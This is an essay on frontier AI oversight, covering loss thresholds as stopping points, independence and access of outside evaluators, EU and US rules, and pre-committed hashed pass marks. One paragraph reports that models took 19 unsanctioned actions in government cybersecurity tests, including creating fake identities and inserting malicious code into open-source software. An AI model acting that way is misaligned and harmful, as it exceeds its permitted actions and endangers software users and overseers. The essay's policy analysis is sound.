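*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) describes a proposal under which each company would commit not to go below a given loss until it could monitor its models well enough. A lower loss means better prediction. According to the article, OpenAI's loss on its own unpublished code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. This means the typical probability the models gave the correct token had risen from about 37 to 47 percent.

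The proposal has advantages. Perplexity is a number that developers can measure early, before the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural measure for setting limits (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Perplexity is also a better measure than computing power, since companies keep finding ways to get more from the same chips.

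*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's reply, publishes the company's own loss curve and explains why loss alone would make a bad limit. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, but it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for good results. The figures in this table come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply. The capability index is Anthropic's own measure.

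| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 is more capable by 12 points. Kaplan adds that such a limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

Companies could also change the reported loss without changing what a model can do, because loss is averaged per token and so depends on how a company splits text into tokens. If its tokens were 10 percent longer, a model that predicted the same text equally well would have a loss of 0.84 instead of 0.76, and the progress since GPT-3.5 would appear a third smaller. Measuring loss per character would fix this problem, but two companies' figures still wouldn't be comparable, because each company measures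 loss on its own private code.

Pachocki wants to use perplexity alongside other measurements, so the example of o3 counts only against using it alone. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out a deeper difficulty with his proposal, which is that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Parliament knew what an error of thirty miles meant for a ship approaching land. A limit of, say, 0.70 would be just as exact, but nobody knows what a model at that level could do. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI has left open both the threshold and how to pass it.

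OpenAI's essays also don't name an outsider to check the numbers. Kaplan suggests combining several measures, including how well a model can evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan also suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies.

### Who lets the observers in

An evaluator can't test an unreleased model unless its developer provides it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes two usual arrangements, in which the developer either agrees to give evaluators access or hires them. The developer controls the terms in both. Developers have reportedly withheld details of their models and given evaluators very little time. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) adds that researchers who test a model without an invitation risk losing access or facing legal threats.

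Evaluators now get more access to AI companies than they used to. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR its most capable internal model, the model's raw reasoning, and private information about how the company used and monitored AI. This let METR study models that the public might never see. But the companies approved which private information METR could publish, and Anthropic did so again for METR's October assessment.

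In November OpenAI began a pilot with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has rules for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

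*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants assessors to check whether its safety cases are sound and whether staff followed them. Companies would get time to fix faults before publication and could request redactions. Delaying publication is sensible when the fault is a security hole that criminals could use, but a redaction that hides whether the model passed is harder to defend.

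Money can also influence an evaluator, even one with excellent access. An evaluation firm that depends on repeat business has a reason not to fail its client, as in financial auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that a lead auditor own no shares in the company under audit, and that everyone else on the team disclose any they hold. This is a modest requirement, but many experts in the field own such shares. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests rotating evaluators so they do not grow too close to the company's staff. It also warns against letting the company control their notes.

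Government institutes do not rely on AI companies as customers. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake identities and to slip malicious code into an open-source project. Most of the 19 actions involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. A company's own testers might have found the same behavior, but the institute had no product to protect when it reported its findings.

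Maskelyne was an observer at H4's Barbados trial even though he was promoting a rival method, which gave him an interest in H4 failing. An evaluator hired by an AI company has the opposite interest, in the model passing. Having a common fund choose and pay evaluators would weaken that interest more than disclosure does, but evaluators would still need the companies to give them access.

### What the law requires

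The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires independent outside assessors under specified conditions, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). The requirement has exceptions, for instance when a company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Signing the code is voluntary, and is one way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but it does not require them to use any.

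The US Congress has not settled whether evaluators should need a licence. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated there, which Politico published in October 2026, would not require one. Licensing would keep out evaluators who don't understand what they are watching, like some of the retired sailors at Greenwich, but it could leave too few to do the work.

The US standards agency, NIST, has a programme called ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) that comes closer to a sea trial. Testers first check that an application does what its developer claims, then others try to make it misbehave, and finally ordinary users try it under normal conditions, which NIST calls field testing. The pilot used modest tasks such as planning meals, giving travel advice and discussing television programmes without spoiling the plot. Its main product so far is a method of scoring such trials. It set no pass mark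 for release, and the tasks were very different from those that worry governments. The field testers were also recruited and given tasks, so the pilot was more like the Oxford chatbot trial than an Atlantic crossing.

### The case for letting companies test

Companies still have to do much of the testing, because they often have evidence that nobody else can get. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Waymo's driverless cars. Public databases list crashes but not how far the cars drove, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them. Waymo had the mileage, so a study it took part in could compare the cars' crash rate over 7.14 million miles with that of human drivers. Lin and colleagues accept that an operator may have to take part in a meaningful evaluation, as long as the operator is open about its data and methods and others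 repeat the work where they can.

A company's staff can also test a model every few days during training and stop the run if something goes wrong, while an outside team may still be negotiating access. Some results should stay secret for a time. If OpenAI had immediately published Astra's attacks on the browser and operating system, criminals could have used them before anyone fixed the flaws.

These are good reasons for a company to run tests, but they do not require it to choose the pass mark or be the only judge of the result. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) complain in *Benchmarking is Broken* that AI tests lack the supervisors and appeals that important human exams have. Selective reporting is also common, and a company that runs ten tests can publish the best three. They propose that testers commit to the questions and answers beforehand by publishing a hash, a short code computed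 from a file that no longer matches if anyone changes the file. A company could also publish a hash of its pass marks, much as William Harrison committed to a written rate before he sailed for Barbados.

An outside evaluator could then compare the file with the full results, including those the company would rather leave out. The company could keep the details of an attack secret while the evaluator published whether the model had passed. The company should also be able to appeal to someone who can see the calculations, which the Board refused Harrison after the voyage to Jamaica.
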